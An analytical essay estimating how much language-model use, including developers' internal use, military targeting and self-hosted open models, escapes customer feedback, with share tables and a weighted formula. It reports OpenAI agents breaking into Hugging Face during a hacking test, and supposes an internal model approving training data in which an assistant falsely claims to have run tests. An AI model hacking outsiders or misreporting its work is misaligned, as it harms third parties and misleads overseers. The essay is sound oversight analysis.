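A researcher who leaves a dozen agents running overnight may get through more text than thousands of people asking for recipes, so tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, measure the amount of work better than a count of users. Computing power also reflects model size, but most records of it combine the use of models with their training. Neither measure depends on what the output is for, whether a recipe or a battle plan. Tokens are probably the best choice for a first estimate limited to the use of general-purpose language models after training, which leaves out older kinds of AI such as the systems that choose adverts.

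### What laboratories use their computers for

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly in 2025 between research and development and inference (running finished models). Epoch AI has to work from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and leaks. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), for example, its figure for Anthropic's capacity relies mainly on a memo to investors from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in how its competitor looked.

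Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives newer figures. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that free access to Claude accounted for at most another $640 million. The table compares these figures with Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025, which both come from press reports.

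| Developer and period | Research, training and any internal use | Serving customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4 billion | $1.8 billion | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free users | Up to 34% |

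Most of the two-thirds of Anthropic's computing that goes to research and development may not be AI use at all, so it doesn't follow that two-thirds of its AI use escapes its customers. Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that research and development includes running experiments at various scales, producing artificial training data, and training models that a company never releases. A model still in training has no users except the people training it.

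When Claude writes the code for an experiment, that is internal deployment, because a finished model is doing a job. When the experiment then trains a small new model on a thousand chips for a week, that use of the chips is development. If Claude generates the training data, that part is deployment again. Anthropic combines all of these uses in its accounts.

Leaving out training and tests makes the estimate clearer but excludes some dangerous activity. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, so the attack would not count as deployment even though it harmed an outsider.

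### How large internal use might be

Anthropic's internal use of Claude is another clue. At the prices Anthropic charges customers, the value of that use first exceeded the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares, in April 2026. The value rose more than 250-fold between January and September, Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

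A 250-fold rise over eight months is close to one doubling a month. If staff cost Anthropic $150 million in April ($400,000 a year for each of 4,500 people), and internal use matched that amount and kept doubling at the same pace, it would have reached $4.8 billion a month by September, after five more doublings. Customers paid Anthropic $16.8 billion from July to September, or $5.6 billion a month, so internal use would have been about 46 per cent of the combined total.

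If nearly all the growth happened by April, September's internal use could have been as low as $150 million, or about 3 per cent.

The higher figure is hard to reach, though not impossible. Serving paying customers costs Anthropic about 15 cents for every dollar they pay. If internal use costs the same to run, $4.8 billion of it would cost about $700 million a month, nearly 40 per cent of Anthropic's monthly computing bill in the second quarter. The calculation also understates how much customers use Claude if many of them have flat subscriptions that give them more use than the same money would buy at list prices.

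Anthropic is only one company, and it may use its own models unusually heavily. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the leading labs together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Other companies that run someone else's model have no internal deployment in the sense used here. Internal use therefore plausibly accounts for about 10 per cent of tokens worldwide, with a low estimate of 3 per cent and a high estimate of 30 per cent.

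### Government use

Officials who promote GenAI.mil have a reason to report large numbers, and they do not always count the same thing. In June, Emil Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026). Three months later, Mazol said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and about 500,000 used it almost daily. That same week, Graham (2026) reported that GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week, which is higher than Mazol's total. Mazol may have been using an old number.

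Most of these people do not seem to use the platform much. By May it had 1.3 million users and had processed 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That averages about 44 prompts per user since the December launch, or roughly two a week.

Token counts suggest heavier use than prompt counts do. IBTimes UK's *US Army Reimposes AI Limits Weeks After Burning Through 'Unlimited' Token Pool* relays an estimate that the Pentagon used roughly 20 billion tokens a day during its 38-day operation in Iran. Even if all 57 million prompts had fallen within those 38 days, they would have averaged about 13,000 tokens each. Either military users were giving the models long documents, or much of the traffic came from agents and from systems other than GenAI.mil.

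IBTimes UK also reports that Army employees shared a pool of 100 million tokens and that each received at least 200,000 a month. At that rate the pool would have covered at most 500 people for one month, so the reported size is probably wrong.

OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, handles more than one trillion tokens a day, according to Aktagon's *State of AI* (2026). The Pentagon's wartime use would be 2 per cent of that. Its share of the world's AI traffic must be smaller, because OpenRouter carries only part of that traffic, but other countries' armed forces add to the military total. Half of one per cent of the world's traffic is a reasonable middle value for all military use.

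The estimate puts the share for civilian government at 1 per cent, with a high value of 3. This is a guess that isn't based on a user count. Civilian agencies around the world employ many more people than armed forces do, but much of their work may not involve a language model yet.

### Open models on people's own machines

OpenRouter's study of its traffic, *State of AI* (2025), covers more than 100 trillion tokens. Open-weight models accounted for about a third of tokens by late 2025, according to a summary, *2025 AI Ecosystem*. This figure has two problems as an estimate of the share of AI use that escapes the original developer.

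OpenRouter's data covers only requests that people send through its service, so it leaves out banks that buy directly from OpenAI and people who use the ChatGPT app. People who choose a service with hundreds of models are probably more willing than most to try cheap or unusual ones. The study also found that creative role-play was an especially common use of open models, which would be unlikely in a sample of office workers. OpenRouter's figure therefore probably overstates how much people use open models worldwide.

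The second problem is that almost none of OpenRouter's traffic is self-hosted, because a model on somebody's own machine sends nothing to OpenRouter. A company runs each model and charges for it, and a dissatisfied developer can switch to another company or model within minutes. The hosts therefore face ordinary commercial pressure, even if complaints never reach the companies that made the models, such as Moonshot or DeepSeek.

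Other ways of counting self-hosted models are also incomplete. Internet scans find only servers that answer requests from strangers, so they miss companies that secure their servers and networks that are cut off from the internet. Counts of published derivatives do not show how many people still run them. The self-hosted share of worldwide AI use is therefore assumed to be 8 per cent, with 2 and 15 per cent as the low and high values.

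### The estimate

Let *s* be a category's share of all use, and *f* the probability that a typical fault in that category gets fixed because customers notice it and want it fixed. An *f* of 1 means that customer feedback always works, and an *f* of 0 that it never does. The share of use that escapes customer feedback is then

*S* = Σ *sᵢ*(1 − *fᵢ*)

where *i* stands for each category in turn and Σ means adding up the results. If internal use is 10 per cent of the total and *f* there is 0.2, it contributes 10 × 0.8, or 8 percentage points.

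Each use goes into only one category to avoid double counting. Internal use is everything a developer does with its own models. Military use is anything else the armed forces run, including open-weight models on their own servers, and civilian government use is anything else civilian public bodies run. The self-hosted category covers open models that private companies and individuals run for themselves. Everything else is ordinary commercial use, including free chatbots and open models that a company hosts for paying customers.

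In the table, the values run from the low estimate through the middle one to the high one.

| Kind of use | Share of use, *s* | How well feedback works, *f* | Contribution to *S* in the middle case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use by developers | 3%, 10%, 30% (inferred) | 0.5, 0.2, 0 (assumed) | 8.0 points |
| Military | 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% (inferred) | 0.6, 0.3, 0 (assumed) | 0.4 points |
| Civilian government | 0.5%, 1%, 3% (assumed) | 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 (assumed) | 0.6 points |
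| Self-hosted open models | 2%, 8%, 15% (assumed) | 0.5, 0.2, 0 (assumed) | 6.4 points |
| Ordinary commercial use | 94.4%, 80.5%, 50% (the remainder) | 0.95, 0.85, 0.7 (assumed) | 12.1 points |

These inputs are all indirect. Anthropic's revenue and computing costs are measured, but estimating the worldwide share for internal use from them takes several steps of inference.

The middle case gives an *S* of about 27 per cent, of which 15 points come from outside ordinary commerce. The low case gives 7 per cent and the high case 65 per cent. Both require every input to err in the same direction, so the true figure is probably closer to the middle.

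The value of *f* for internal use is only 0.2 because complaints from laboratory staff, however useful, do not count as customer feedback. It is above zero because customers may report the same fault in a similar model on sale. Counting staff as customers and raising *f* to 0.8 would give an *S* of about 21 per cent.

The Pentagon can choose between Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil and uses them mostly for ordinary office work, so customer feedback should work to some extent. It will probably work less well as the department follows Mazol's plan to put leading models on its secret and top secret networks. For self-hosted models, the strength of feedback varies a lot. Airbnb can retrain its customised Qwen models when guests complain, while a hobbyist with a downloaded model usually puts up with its faults.

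### What changes the result most

*S* depends most on how well feedback works in ordinary commerce. With the other inputs at their middle values, lowering *f* for commercial use from 0.95 to 0.7 raises *S* from 19 to about 40 per cent. Commercial use is so large that a small weakness in its feedback adds more to *S* than all military use does.

A value of 0.85 is fairly generous. If observation, choice, transmission and incentive each hold independently 96 per cent of the time, all four hold at once about 85 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, the figure is 66 per cent.

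The link between customers and developers can be weak even when every customer pays. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 to 25 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue from running models came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which puts another company between the user and the developer. Since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of Microsoft's revenue from hosting its models, so when a customer stops using one of them on Azure, Microsoft loses revenue but OpenAI loses none directly.

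Some paying customers also want to use AI in ways its developer prohibits. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other laboratories copying Claude's abilities. Those laboratories would be unlikely to complain that Claude was too easy to copy.

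The share of internal use has the second-largest effect on *S*, only slightly smaller than the largest. If it is 3 per cent instead of 10, *S* falls to 23 per cent, and if it is 30, *S* rises to 40. The share of self-hosted models matters about half as much. Varying the share of military or civilian government use across its whole range changes *S* by only about one percentage point.

Better figures for the armed forces would therefore do little to improve this estimate. Laboratories could improve it much more by reporting how many tokens their own staff and agents use, separately from training and experiments. Anthropic must already track this use in some form, since it can put a price on it.

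### The customers who remain

The middle case arguably supports the market argument, because four-fifths of use has a customer who pays for the AI or chooses it. Even in the high case, half does. The share would be far larger if measured by people instead of use, because hundreds of millions of people use ordinary chatbots, while the heaviest internal users number in the thousands.

Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Five unnamed customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue over nine months, so a complaint from any of them would get attention.

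Some evidence suggests that this pressure works. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent between the second and third quarters, which was slow by its standards. Thezvi attributes part of the slowdown to people disliking three of its models, Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and expects the better-liked Opus 5.5 to help it recover. He also mentions a strong competing model from OpenAI, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data, and a possible seasonal dip. If he is right about the models, customers spent less than they might have and then got a better product, though they may have disliked the models' abilities more than their conduct.

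OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, describes the same process in more general terms in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026). She writes that better models bring more use and more learning, and that "those signals flow back through the system". She was explaining OpenAI's strategy to the public, so she had no reason to dwell on the signals that get lost.

### Weighting by what is at stake

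So far every token has counted equally, which is hard to defend when some of them help to decide whom to attack. To allow for this, multiply each category's share by a weight *w* for how serious a typical mistake would be:

*S*(weighted) = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*(1 − *fᵢ*) ÷ Σ *wᵢsᵢ*

Harper reports that more than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's platform for analysing battlefield data and selecting targets. If a tenth of military tokens go into decisions about targets, those decisions make up 0.05 per cent of all AI use in the middle case. A second illustrative assumption is that a mistake in those decisions is 1,000 times as serious as an average mistake elsewhere.

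The targeting work, which accounts for one token in 2,000, then carries a weight equal to half of today's total. This raises the weighted total from 100 units to about 150, a third of which is targeting work. If *f* stays at 0.3, 35 of the 50 added units escape customer feedback. Adding the 27 units that already escaped gives about 62 out of 150, which raises the weighted *S* from 27 to 42 per cent.

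With a weight of 100 instead of 1,000, the result would be only 29 per cent. The right weight depends on how one compares a death with a very large number of spoiled essays and wrong refunds, which no survey can settle. It also depends on whether an officer checks the output, since a mistake that is caught may do no harm. Some commercial uses would need higher weights too, because people ask ordinary chatbots about overdoses and chest pain, and those conversations are far more numerous than military ones.

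### Use that shapes the next models

Weighting by immediate harm still leaves out the effect internal use can have on later models. Anthropic says that "each version of Claude is used to help build the next". Claude runs experiments and safety tests there, prepares training data, and writes and reviews code. A fault in any of these tasks can end up in a product that millions of people use.

For example, an internal model might check a million training examples and wrongly approve 2,000 in which an assistant claims to have run tests that it never ran. The job might take an afternoon and would add very little to any count of tokens. The next model might learn from those examples that such claims are acceptable, and make them to customers every day for months.

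Customers could correct that fault after the release. Programmers would find that their software did not work, complain, and perhaps switch to another provider. So the market argument still applies, after a delay, to much of what happens inside laboratories.

Correction takes longer, and may never come, when customers can't easily see the fault. If the internal model had approved examples of slightly careless safety research, hardly any customer would notice the result. The new model would then help prepare its successor's data, and would be bad at detecting carelessness in the same kind of research.

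Anthropic has strong reasons to rely on this process more. It told investors that it expects to get much more out of Claude in developing new models, and thezvi takes the filing to mean that the company would lose to its rivals if it held back. Internal use cannot keep doubling every month, because five more months at that pace would take it from $4.8 billion to over $150 billion a month, far more than Anthropic's computers could handle. But much slower growth could still outpace sales, which would raise *S* even if nothing changed for any customer.
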